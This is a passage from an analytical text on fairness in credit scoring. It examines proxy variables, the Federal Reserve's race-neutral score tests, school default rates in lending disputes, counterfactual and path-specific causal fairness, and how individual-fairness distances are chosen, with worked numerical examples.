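The district in the loan file predicts default only because it reveals who belongs to the minority. In the south, 13.9 percent of borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.8 percent in the north, so the district would be useful to a model without data on race. But in each district, 5 percent of majority borrowers and 15 percent of minority borrowers defaulted.

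An analyst can check for this by comparing how much a characteristic predicts among all borrowers with how much it predicts among members of the same group. The table shows this comparison for the three characteristics, along with the results of the Input Accountability Test. The last column averages the figures for the two groups, giving more weight to the group in which the characteristic varies more.

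| Characteristic | Gap between groups | Gap that default does not explain | Extra default risk, all borrowers | Extra default risk, same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier late payment | 5 points | 0 points | 35.3 points | 34.5 points |
| High-default school | 31 points | 29.2 points | 8.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Lives in the south | 70 points | 68.1 points | 7.1 points | 0 points |

Under both methods, late payments may count as essential and the district may not, but the results differ for the school. Bartlett and colleagues would remove it because it counts against so many minority borrowers who repay. Under the other method, about 5 of its 8.6 points remain among people of the same group, so the lender could argue for keeping it with a smaller weight.

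Taken literally, the words "at least in part" would also rule out late payments, because they lose 0.8 points. A characteristic that is more common in a group with a higher default rate will usually lose a little predictive power in this comparison. The analyst therefore has to choose a threshold for the definition.

### The Federal Reserve's test of scoring variables

In 2010, economists at the Federal Reserve reported a test of this kind on the credit records mentioned at the start of this section, which they had matched to Social Security data on race, sex and age. They followed the industry's usual steps to build a credit score from 312 candidate characteristics for 232,467 people. They then re-estimated it in eight ways that removed the influence of race, age or sex. One version used only white borrowers. Another included everyone but accounted for race separately, and then scored people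 as if they all belonged to the same group.

Black borrowers' scores rose by 0.1 points or less on the 100-point scale in the race-neutral versions. They should have risen more if a characteristic had been lowering them by serving as a proxy for race. Scores for men and women also hardly changed in the sex-neutral versions. The economists then repeated the selection of characteristics for each version, in case the original model had omitted a useful one, and again found little change by race or sex.

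This is good evidence that the score did not get its predictive power from race. It does not show that the characteristics measured everyone equally well, because the economists did not check whether Black borrowers who repaid had worse-looking files than white borrowers who repaid. The 28-point gap between the two groups' average scores was almost the same after the test. The study also used a model built for research and left out the 23 percent of the original sample who lacked at least one of two commercial scores, generally because they had too few active accounts.

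The result was different for age. In the age-neutral versions, the average score rose by 1.2 to 1.4 points for people aged 62 or over and fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points for people under 30. The economists traced the change to one characteristic, the average age of a person's accounts, in the part of the model that scored people with several accounts and no serious payment problems. Compared with a typical young borrower's account age, a typical older borrower's multiplied the odds of good performance by about 2.1 in the original model and by about 2.6 in the age-neutral versions.

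The length of a person's history predicted repayment better among people of the same age than between people of different ages. This may be surprising, since a characteristic that gets predictive power from age should predict less well once age is accounted for. Combining the ages had weakened the relationship between length of history and repayment, which slightly helped the young and hurt the old.

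Recent immigrants are the difficult case because their short American credit histories make their files resemble those of much younger people. Foreign-born borrowers tended to repay better than native-born borrowers with the same score, and the economists attributed this partly to their short histories. Yet the age-neutral versions lowered recent immigrants' scores by another 0.6 to 0.7 points. Among people with several accounts and clean records, dropping the average age of accounts instead raised recent immigrants' scores by 5.7 points relative to native-born borrowers' scores.

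Correcting the characteristic for acting as a proxy for age therefore makes it a worse measure of immigrants' reliability. The economists recommended leaving it in the model, because the effect by age was small and removing it would make the model much less accurate. They suggested obtaining immigrants' credit records from their home countries, which would address the measurement problem directly. Until a lender has such records, length of credit history should stay on the disputed list.

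### When many inputs combine

Gillis thinks that inspecting inputs is the wrong approach for models that use machine learning. To show why, she used mortgage applications from a Boston Federal Reserve dataset with more than 40 variables. She trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 of the applications to predict default, then applied it to another 2,000.

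Deleting a protected attribute did little to hide it. Gillis could still use the remaining variables to predict marital status with an AUC of 0.9, and whether an applicant was older or younger than the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84. Removing race and the ten variables most correlated with it narrowed but did not close the gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants.

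She also reports that the ordinary loan variables revealed whether an applicant was Black more accurately than postcode areas did. But the AUCs in her text are 0.86 for postcode areas and 0.79 for the loan variables, which would mean the opposite. Her description of the graph supports her conclusion, so she may have swapped the two AUCs.

The simulation is stronger evidence about whether variables can act as proxies than about discrimination. The dataset did not record defaults, so Gillis simulated them from a model of which applications lenders had refused, adjusted to match published default rates. If those lenders had discriminated, the simulated default risk would reflect their discrimination. Even with real defaults, a gap that remains after ten variables are removed could come from a true difference in risk, from proxies or from both.

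But her point about combinations is sound. Bartlett and colleagues anticipate it by saying that an analyst could repeat their test on nonlinear functions of the inputs, but they leave the details open. Those details matter in the phone-plan example, where only the combination of plan type and application channel revealed group membership. If default is equally common in all four combinations, both characteristics pass the Input Accountability Test. So does the total score, which averages 10 points in each group. Only the lender's decisions fail, because the lender accepts everyone outside the protected group but only half of the people in it. An analyst should therefore run the test on the decisions as well as the inputs.

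Gillis also worries that restricting inputs could make it harder for some people to borrow. About 11 percent of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3 percent had a record that a common scoring model could not score. New kinds of data might help some of these people borrow, but a rule that allowed only familiar characteristics would exclude such data. This is a fair objection to a fixed list of approved inputs, but a weaker one to a test that new characteristics, such as rent payment records, could pass.

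She proposes instead that a regulator apply each lender's pricing rule to the same set of hypothetical borrowers. The regulator could then check whether similarly situated borrowers pay the same, and whether the rule widens the gaps between groups compared with some baseline. This would catch combinations of inputs that a review of individual inputs misses. But it can't replace that review, because the regulator would still need a list of essential attributes to decide which borrowers are similarly situated.

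### School default rates

The dispute over Upstart's educational data shows how the rules work in practice. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the company's offers to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method. In the company's favour, Gillis cites a 2019 CFPB finding about the lender that received the Bureau's first no-action letter, which was Upstart. The lender's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model and charged rates that were 16 percent lower on average. But that comparison covers the whole model, so it doesn't show what the school data contributed.

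Later that year, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, and it looked for alternative models with smaller gaps. The last report ended with Upstart and the monitor disagreeing about how much accuracy the company should have to give up. By then the argument had moved from whether a school is a legitimate input to how the model as a whole performed.

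Massachusetts challenged a school variable more directly. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the average default rate at each applicant's school, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. The case settled, so no court ruled on whether the variable was lawful.

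A school's default rate would satisfy a rule that required an attribute only to predict default. It would probably fail the Input Accountability Test because, as the loan file shows, graduates who repay are still judged by their classmates' record. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the answer depends on how well the rate predicts default among borrowers of the same race, which a lender would have to measure.

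The argument that a school helps predict earnings is weak in refinancing, because most applicants already have a job and the lender can ask what they earn, much as the prison could have tested strength. The argument is stronger for a new graduate with no earnings yet. But the lender could still use the average pay of the school's graduates in the applicant's subject, which is a closer measure of likely earnings than the graduates' default rate. Average pay may also differ by race, so the lender would have to test that figure too.

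Insurers face similar questions, and two states have told them to look for proxies. In guidance issued in July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services expects insurers to show that outside data and AI systems do not act as proxies for protected classes in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination. Insurers that find a disproportionate effect must have a legitimate explanation and search for a less discriminatory alternative. A 2021 Colorado law covers outside data that correlates with a protected attribute and harms the group by more than the data's "reasonable correlation" with insurance losses and costs would justify. A 2023 draft rule would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, and to examine individual data sources if a group's approval rate was at least 5 percentage points lower. The Colorado law's wording is close to the Input Accountability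 Test, since both permit a difference between groups only as far as the target explains it.

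## Deciding what else changes when the protected attribute is changed

A common test for discrimination is to change the sex or race recorded in an applicant's file, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score changes. Svea Ekonomi's score would have failed this test because sex was one of its inputs. But a model that doesn't use the attribute always passes, since changing an unused field can't affect the score. A lender that scored applicants only by district would pass the test for race, even in a completely segregated city.

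The test holds every other characteristic fixed. But if a female applicant had been a man, her salary and career might have been different too, and the analyst has to decide which of these differences to count. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, quote a US appeals court that asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". They take "everything else" to mean characteristics relevant to the job. Taken literally, the phrase would also cover the district where someone lives, so redlining would pass the test.

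### Drawing a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows which characteristics the analyst believes influence others. An arrow from one characteristic to another means that changing the first would directly change the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. The descendants of a characteristic are all those that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

Three patterns are common. In a chain, such as sex → employment → score, the first characteristic influences the last through the middle one. In a fork, one characteristic influences two others. For example, a mother's race influences both her child's race and the district where the child grows up, so race and district correlate even if neither causes the other. In a collider, two characteristics influence a third. If a lender approves people for either a high income or a clean record, approved borrowers with low incomes will tend to have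 clean records, even if income and record are unrelated among all applicants.

To calculate anything, the analyst also needs an equation for each characteristic that others influence. Suppose a score gives one point per year of employment, and the analyst believes that women have three years less than they would have had as men, because they more often leave work to care for children:

years of employment = background + 3 if the applicant is a man

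The background is everything else that affects employment, such as age, health and luck. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a three-step way to answer "what if" questions with such equations. For a woman with five years of employment, the analyst first works out her background, which is 5, then changes her sex in the equation, and then recalculates her employment, which becomes eight years. Her score rises from 5 to 8, a gap of three points. If the analyst holds her employment fixed instead, her score stays at 5 and the gap is zero.

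### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, let all the descendants of the protected attribute change with it. They call a score counterfactually fair if, for every value y,

P(score would be y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(score would be y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, a is the applicant's actual value, a′ is any other value and x is the rest of the file. Both sides describe the same person, and they are probabilities because we can rarely infer someone's background exactly from a file. The employment score fails by three points.

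A lender can satisfy the definition by using only characteristics that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly, but sex or race may influence nearly everything in a credit file. The lender can instead remove the protected attribute's effect from each characteristic before scoring. For example, if being a man adds three years of employment, the lender would subtract three years from every man's employment, so that a woman with five years and a man with eight get the same score.

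This requires the lender to know each applicant's sex. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the red-car example, in which an insurer can separate recklessness from a group's liking for red by including both race and car colour in its regression. In a test on 21,790 American law students, predictions of first-year grades based on background were 3 to 4 percent less accurate than predictions that just left out race and sex.

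Counterfactual fairness can require a lender to bear losses caused by other people's discrimination. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified Black applicants, who then default more often because they have no wages. Race now influences default, so even a perfect prediction of default would be counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues accept this result because the borrowers had no control over the employers' prejudice. But to satisfy the definition, the lender would have to treat an unemployed applicant as if she had the job she was denied, even though she is more likely to default without it. Many people who think the employers acted wrongly would still not expect the lender to pay for it.

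*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to equal approval rates. If nothing influences both the protected attribute and the other inputs, a counterfactually fair score has the same distribution in every group, so a single cutoff approves the same share of each. Equal rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness, however. If a lender approves the safest men and a random selection of women at equal rates, a risky woman would have had a worse chance as a man. Rosenblatt responds that a simple modification can make any rule with equal rates counterfactually fair, and that lenders should preserve the order of individuals within each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

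### Resolving variables and proxy variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) lets the analyst accept some of the protected attribute's influence. It defines a resolving variable as one that the attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A proxy variable is a descendant of the attribute whose influence on the decision the analyst rejects.

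If employment is a resolving variable, the analyst holds it fixed and the gap in the example is zero. A woman and a man who each have eight years of employment must then get the same score. If employment is not resolving, the man with eight years should be compared with the woman who has five, because their backgrounds match. Choosing a resolving variable is therefore the same as choosing an essential attribute, and should be justified on the same grounds. The analyst has to make this choice, because the diagram shows only its consequences. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes the work by Kilbertus and colleagues, describes marking variables in this way as making "deliberate judgment calls".

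The analyst also needs a rule for characteristics that nobody has marked as resolving variables or proxies. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic viewpoint, any influence of the protected attribute is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the benevolent viewpoint, any influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose a lender has 40 characteristics that sex may influence, and its analyst marks 15 as resolving and 5 as proxies. Influence through the other 20 is a problem under the sceptic viewpoint but acceptable under the benevolent one. Disputed characteristics are the most likely to remain unmarked, so the choice of rule may matter more than any single label.

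Deleting a proxy variable is enough only if it influences none of the remaining inputs. If living in the south of a city lowers the value of an applicant's home and the model uses that value, the district still affects the score.

Weerts and colleagues point out that this definition of a proxy is narrower than a statistical one, because it requires the protected attribute to influence the characteristic. The district where someone grew up may predict their race very well, but in the fork described above it is not a descendant of their race. The mother's race is not a descendant either, so a lender could apparently use it in the score and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues reply that the analyst should add the mother's race to the list of protected attributes. The district would then be a descendant of a protected attribute, and the lender could no longer use it freely.

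### Accepting some paths and rejecting others

The same characteristic can transmit both acceptable and unacceptable effects of the protected attribute, so some researchers judge whole paths through the causal diagram. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along paths that the analyst disallows, and the choice of paths depends on the decision being made. For example, a fitness test that favours men may be appropriate when hiring builders but not when hiring accountants.

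*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies this idea to individuals. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along only the unfair paths. Changing an attribute along one path but not another is similar to using a nicotine patch, which gives the wearer a smoker's nicotine without the smoke.

To extend the employment example, suppose the score also gives one point per $1,000 of savings. Each year of employment adds $1,000 to savings, and men save another $2,000 because of higher pay. The woman with five years of employment has $7,000, so her score is 12. The table shows what her score would be as a man.

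| What the analyst holds fixed | Employment | Savings | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and savings | 5 years | $7,000 | 12 | 0 |
| Employment only | 5 years | $9,000 | 14 | 2 |
| Savings only | 8 years | $7,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Neither | 8 years | $12,000 | 20 | 8 |

An analyst who judges each path separately has more options. She might accept the points that a longer career adds directly but reject those it adds by increasing savings. The comparison would then combine five years of employment with $12,000 of savings, giving a gap of 5 points, which is not in the table. If she rejects every path, the result is counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

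The number of paths grows quickly as more characteristics influence each other, and each path needs a justification. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it tedious in practice to judge every path and think labelling variables covers most cases.

### Scoring everyone as the same race

Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, draws such a diagram for lending. In it, race influences both creditworthiness and characteristics such as postcode and education, which may themselves affect creditworthiness. Lam treats the influence of postcode on creditworthiness as legal, but treats the correlation that arises because race influences both as illegal.

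To separate them, the lender trains its model with race as an input and then scores every applicant as if they were white. This resembles one of the race-neutral scores that Federal Reserve economists built. Applied to the loan file in the previous section, it would remove the district's effect completely, because the district predicted default only by revealing race. A model using only district and race would give everyone the majority's 5 percent risk, although 10 percent of all borrowers defaulted. The lender would have to raise all the estimates before setting a cutoff or a price, and even then they would be wrong for both groups.

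The method can't separate the two influences when almost everyone with a given value of a variable belongs to one group. Lam's example is attendance at a historically Black college. Few white people attend one, so the data cannot show how attendance affects creditworthiness apart from race. Lam recommends removing or replacing that value while keeping the rest of the education variable.

A score built this way can still violate counterfactual fairness. In the loan file, attending a high-default school would still add about 5 percentage points to a borrower's estimated risk. If race influences which school people attend, changing an applicant's race would change her school and therefore her score. Lam has in effect made school a resolving variable after removing its correlation with race. Lam also leaves ordinary credit data unadjusted, assuming that they measure creditworthiness and do not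 act as proxies, but the uneven reporting of payday loans is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### What fairness cost on the German Credit data

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the German Credit data, with sex as the protected attribute. They rejected the influence of sex through savings, housing and current account status, but accepted its influence through loan size and length. They corrected the first three characteristics for the influence of sex and kept the rest of the information in them. The model classified 76 percent of 300 test borrowers correctly, with or without the correction.

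The data cannot support the conclusion that fairness here requires no trade-off. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) reports that 11 of the 20 characteristics in the widely used version needed correcting. For example, swapped labels listed 96.3 percent of borrowers as foreign workers, when the true figure was 3.7 percent. The code for sex and marital status puts single men in the same category as women who are not single, so nobody can recover every borrower's sex. This coding may also explain why Sonna and Grastien found no single women who wanted car loans.

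Szepannek and Lübke therefore used the corrected data and invented each borrower's sex. They labelled borrowers with no current account or an overdrawn one as men, and those with money in the account as women. They assumed a simple chain:

sex → account status → default

They then switched the sex of up to half the borrowers at random to see what happened as the link between sex and account status weakened.

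Their algorithm first uses a regression to predict account status from sex. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual status, leaving a remainder that shows how much better or worse a borrower's status is than the average for their sex. Finally, it builds the score from this remainder and four uncorrected characteristics: the loan's length, its purpose, credit history and savings. This is the same idea as scoring the background in the employment example.

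In the table of results, the link between sex and account status runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The unfairness index compares the two sexes' approval rates, and Szepannek and Lübke treat anything above 0.25 as unfair. For instance, approval rates of 80 and 55 percent would give an index of about 0.30. The ordinary model's AUC was always 0.78, because it did not use sex.

| Link between sex and account status | Unfairness, ordinary model | Unfairness, corrected model | AUC, corrected model |
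|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

The correction did not measurably reduce accuracy until the link was very strong. With only 300 test borrowers, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ordinary model runs from about 0.72 to 0.83, so even the largest loss could be due to chance. The simulation was also an easy case, since sex influenced only one of the five characteristics. If it influenced all five, the lender would have to correct them all and would probably lose more accuracy.

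The corrected model also gives men and women different points for the same account. In one version, a man with a well-funded account gets 36 points and a woman with the same account gets 15, on a scale where an extra 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. American lenders could not use such a scorecard, because ECOA forbids them to score applicants by sex. The corrected model would also fail the common test that changes only the recorded sex, while the ordinary model would pass despite its much larger gap in approval rates.

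### When several diagrams fit the same data

Szepannek and Lübke drew an arrow from sex to account status, although they had assigned sex based on account status. Their algorithm still worked because a regression uses only the association between the two, not the direction of the arrow. With real data, an analyst who drew an arrow the wrong way might never find out.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that this can change whether a score is acceptable. They construct two diagrams that produce identical data. In one, group membership influences a characteristic Q, and Q alone determines the risk of default. In the other, group membership influences default by another route, and Q is the sum of group membership and a second characteristic. The best possible score equals Q in both. If Q is a resolving variable, the score is acceptable under the first diagram, but under the second it uses group membership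 directly. The lender cannot find out which diagram is right with any statistical test. The two diagrams produce identical data only because of an exact numerical coincidence, though Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors.

People who agree on which variables cause which may still disagree about the equations. Suppose half of the women have two years of employment and half have five, while half of the men have five and half have eight. One account is that every woman would have had three more years as a man. Another is that the women with two years would have had eight, and those with five would still have had five. Both accounts fit the data, but a woman with five years has lost three years under the first and none under the second. No experiment could show which is right, because nobody can observe her as both a woman and a man.

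Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, and recommend treating any diagram as provisional. They also suggest making a score approximately fair under several competing models at once. This is a sensible precaution, but it can mean discarding useful information. A score that was exactly fair under both accounts of women's employment would have to give all four kinds of applicant the same number of points, so it could not use employment at all.

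When the data and assumptions are too weak to measure the effect along a disallowed path, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure than apply a makeshift correction that preserves discrimination. A lender that has to decide on loans in the meantime can at least calculate the gap under each plausible causal diagram. If a characteristic produces a large gap under all of them, uncertainty about the arrows is a poor reason to ignore it.

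### Whether sex can change on its own

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) objects to the causal diagrams themselves. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the others. The paper argues that this assumption fails for sex and race because many of their supposed effects are part of what these categories are.

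Their analogy is Catholicism. Practices and beliefs such as attending Sunday Mass and believing in the authority of the Pope help make Catholicism what it is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. An analyst who draws arrows from "Catholic" to these practices and beliefs, then asks how being Catholic affects some outcome with them held fixed, is treating parts of Catholicism as its effects.

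They apply the argument to the university whose women applied to more competitive departments. They say that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject, so it is unclear what it would mean to change an applicant's sex without changing the meaning of her choice of department. The same could apply to employment. If society expects mothers to leave work, a three-year gap in a woman's career may not be the same characteristic as a three-year gap in a man's.

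They also argue that isolating the "direct effect" of sex would remove much of what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but this would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because attached earlobes have no social significance. Sex has social significance partly because of patterns in work and education that a causal diagram treats as effects of sex. Isolating the direct effect excludes those patterns.

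Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this by treating "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application and see whether employers respond differently. Weinberger (2023) develops this reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Such an experiment changes a signal of race but not race itself, so it can detect discrimination even if race is a social construction.

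This is a good defence of experiments on loan officers who read names, but it helps much less with an automated score that never receives a name. Weinberger acknowledges that redlining through proxies is a harder case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category, then making a moral argument about which uses of it are wrong, but they offer no method for deciding which characteristics are part of the category.

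A lender can ask whether a woman should get the same score as a real man with the same employment, or as one with three more years of employment, instead of asking what her score would have been if she were a man. This comparison doesn't require imagining a change in sex alone, but the lender has to defend its choice of match as a judgement about fairness rather than a finding about causes.

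## Setting the distance and comparing applicants one by one

To compare real applicants, an analyst has to use the essential attributes to calculate a distance between each pair, then decide how differently two people at that distance may be treated. The arithmetic is simple, but the choices behind it can reverse the result for the same two people.

Suppose P earns $52,000 a year and spends 30 percent of it on debt payments, while Q earns $49,000 and spends 33 percent. They live in different parts of the city, and the lender has an index that rates postcodes by past defaults. The lender's model gives P an 80 percent chance of approval and Q a 55 percent chance.

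Dollars and percentages can't be added together, so the analyst divides each difference by the attribute's standard deviation, which measures how widely applicants vary. If this is $30,000 for income and 10 percentage points for the debt ratio, P and Q are 0.1 apart on income and 0.3 apart on debt. They are 2.0 apart on the postcode index. The analyst then multiplies each figure by a weight (here 1 for every attribute) and adds the results to get the distance. For each unit of distance, two applicants' chances of approval may differ by up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

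| Attributes in the distance | Distance | Largest gap allowed | Actual gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt ratio | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | violation |
| Income, debt ratio and postcode index | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.25 | pass |

The applicants and the lender's treatment of them are the same in both rows. Giving the postcode half weight as a compromise wouldn't help Q. The distance would be 1.4 and the allowed gap 0.28, and the pair passes the test at any postcode weight of 0.425 or more. Adding an attribute to a sum like this can never reduce the distance between two people, so a lender that keeps adding attributes can only make the test easier to pass.

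### Scales, weights and tolerance

A few extreme applicants can distort a scale based on standard deviations. If some millionaires apply and the standard deviation of income rises from $30,000 to $90,000, the distance between two ordinary applicants whose incomes differ by $30,000 falls from 1 to 0.33, and the lender has to treat them more alike. Using the logarithm of income avoids most of this problem. It also makes a $10,000 difference count for more at an income of $20,000 than at $200,000, which is sensible for a loan.

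Categorical attributes such as type of employment need another method. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) uses generic distances, including Hamming distance, which counts the attributes on which two people differ, and Gower's distance, which handles both categories and numbers. Gower's distance divides each numerical difference by the attribute's range, counts a mismatched category as 1 and averages the results. Small and colleagues warn that using many attributes can dilute the importance of each one. With Gower's distance, a mismatch in type of employment adds 0.5 to the distance if there are two attributes but only 0.05 if there are twenty.

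Weights can correct for this, and repayment data are a reasonable basis for setting them. If a change of one standard deviation in the debt ratio shifts the risk of default by 4 points and the same change in income shifts it by 2, the debt ratio should get twice the weight. But the analyst should do this only for attributes already accepted as essential. Otherwise the postcode will get a weight simply because it predicts default.

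The analyst can set the tolerance by asking reviewers about a few sample pairs. If they would accept a gap of at most 10 percentage points in approval probability between applicants who are half a unit apart, the constant is 0.2. This is quite strict, since one applicant can be certain of approval and another certain of refusal only if they are at least 5 units apart.

A hard cutoff breaks that limit, and randomising near it, as Dwork and colleagues' definition allows, doesn't necessarily help. Small and colleagues examine a rule that gives everyone within a band of credit scores the same chance of a loan. In their example, a white applicant with a score of 25 has a 50 percent chance and one with 24.5 has none, although the second is only 1.03 times as likely to default. An applicant with 49.5 also has a 50 percent chance, despite being far less likely to default than the one with 25. Small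 and colleagues replace the steps with a curve, so the chance of approval rises gradually with the score.

The analyst also has to choose which pairs to check. Ten thousand applicants form almost 50 million pairs, most of them too far apart to be informative, so it is more practical to compare each applicant with, say, the ten nearest others. For each violation, the analyst should record the distance, the allowed and actual gaps, and which applicant did worse. For example, the gap between P and Q exceeds the allowed gap by 17 points when the postcode is left out. It also helps to count the applicants involved, because one badly treated person can produce ten violations. If 300 violations involve one majority and one minority applicant, and the minority applicant did worse in 240 of them, the lender has to explain a pattern of worse treatment for minority applicants, not just random inconsistency.

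### Who decides what counts as similar

Experts can set the scales and weights directly, as in the example. Bank examiners in the United States often work without a formula. Under the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), they look for refused applicants from a protected group who came close to approval, and compare their files with those of approved applicants from another group who seem no better qualified. An examiner can notice things that a distance leaves out, such as a loan officer helping one applicant explain a late payment but not another. However, the work is slow, and like the regulator in the Apple Card case, the examiner usually checks only whether the lender followed its own standards.

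Researchers have also tried to learn the distance from data. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) calculates distance from every attribute except those that experts list as protected. It then rewrites each person's record as a mixture of a few typical records, trying to preserve those distances. The paper notes that the experts' list would ideally also include strong correlates of a protected attribute, such as area, but usually doesn't. The postcode would therefore count in full towards the distance between P and Q.

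Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) took nearly the opposite approach in *Training individually fair ML models with sensitive subspace robustness*. In one version of their method, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other characteristics. The classifier's weights define a direction, meaning the combination of characteristics that best separates the groups, and the distance ignores any difference along it:

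distance² = sum of squared differences − (difference along the direction)²

Suppose a classifier for race gives weights of 0.6 to income, 0.8 to the postcode index and 0 to the debt ratio. If P has the higher income and the higher index, P and Q differ by 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.66 along this direction. Their straight-line distance is 2.02, which would allow a gap of 0.40. The correction reduces the distance to 1.16 and the allowed gap to 0.23, so the pair narrowly violates fairness.

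Now suppose P earned $3,000 less than Q instead of $3,000 more. The corrected distance would rise to 1.31 and the allowed gap to 0.26, so the pair would pass the test, even though P's better treatment would be harder to justify. The distance would rise because less of the difference between the two applicants would lie along the direction that separates the races.

The corrected distance assumes that whatever distinguishes the groups is irrelevant to the loan. This is plausible for a postcode but much less so for income. Two people who differ by 0.6 standard deviations in income and 0.8 on the postcode index, in the same direction, would have a distance of zero, although one has more money to repay the loan. Lahoti and colleagues' distance assumes that everything outside the list of protected attributes is relevant, so proxies can justify unequal treatment. Neither method can determine from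 the data which part of a group difference should count.

### A learned distance in a credit model

In *Identifying, measuring, and mitigating individual unfairness for supervised learning models*, Shahsavarifar, Chandran and colleagues (2023) tested learned distances on credit risk for Microsoft and the consultancy EY. They decided against asking a human auditor to point out unfair pairs during training because they thought this would be impractical with large amounts of data and could introduce bias. Instead, they used a two-step method on 52,588 records from a public dataset on loan defaults.

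In the first step, they learned a distance from 8,501 records that included gender. They then trained the credit model on 23,145 other records that excluded it. In this second step, the method searches for counterparts who are close to an applicant under the learned distance but for whom the model performs badly, and trains the model to do better on them. One version, SenSR, can create artificial counterparts but works only with smooth models such as neural networks. The other, IFGB, uses only real applicants from the training data and also works with decision trees.

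The table shows the results for the 20,942 borrowers in the test set.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | Defaulters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.677 | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| Neural network with SenSR | 0.655 | 62.3% | 38.0% |
| Decision trees, ordinary | 0.685 | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| Decision trees with IFGB | 0.665 | 66.7% | 45.7% |

Both methods made the models slightly worse at ranking borrowers by risk. The higher accuracy of the decision trees is misleading, because the corrected model mostly predicted fewer defaults. Only 19 percent of the test borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would have been 81 percent accurate.

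Shahsavarifar and colleagues measured individual fairness as the share of close pairs in which both people received the same prediction, and found that both methods increased it. A lender that refused everybody would score 100 percent on this measure. They also judged closeness with the learned distance they had used in training, so the improvement is evidence that the training worked but not that the distance was right.

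They concluded that the correction did not worsen group fairness. This is roughly true for the neural network, where the gap between men and women in the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged as defaulters fell from 5.3 to 5.2 points. For the decision trees, that gap grew from 5.6 to 5.9 points, and the gaps in accuracy and missed defaulters also widened a little.

### Comparing a firm with its peers

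*Peer-induced Fairness* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2024) compares each applicant with peers from another group instead of with its nearest neighbours. The study covers small and medium-sized firms seeking finance in the UK, and treats being a micro-firm as a protected attribute, although discrimination law doesn't protect firms by size. It uses each firm's other characteristics to estimate how likely the firm is to be a micro-firm. A micro-firm's peers are larger firms with similar estimates, and the audit checks whether the model treats the micro-firm better or worse than those peers.

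The audit covered 1,007 of the 1,719 micro-firms. It classed 41.5 percent as treated worse than their peers, 56.4 percent as treated better and 2.5 percent as treated fairly. (The published shares total 100.4 percent.) Fang and colleagues emphasise the 41.5 percent as evidence of discrimination, but the audit classed more micro-firms as treated better than as treated worse. When a test finds almost nobody fairly treated, it may be picking up differences too small to matter.

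The choice of peers is a bigger problem. Two firms can have the same estimated chance of being a micro-firm, one because it has few assets and the other because it has low sales. Matching on a single estimate like this can make two groups comparable on average, but it doesn't make the firms in each pair alike. It is therefore better suited to measuring an average gap than to showing that a particular firm suffered discrimination.

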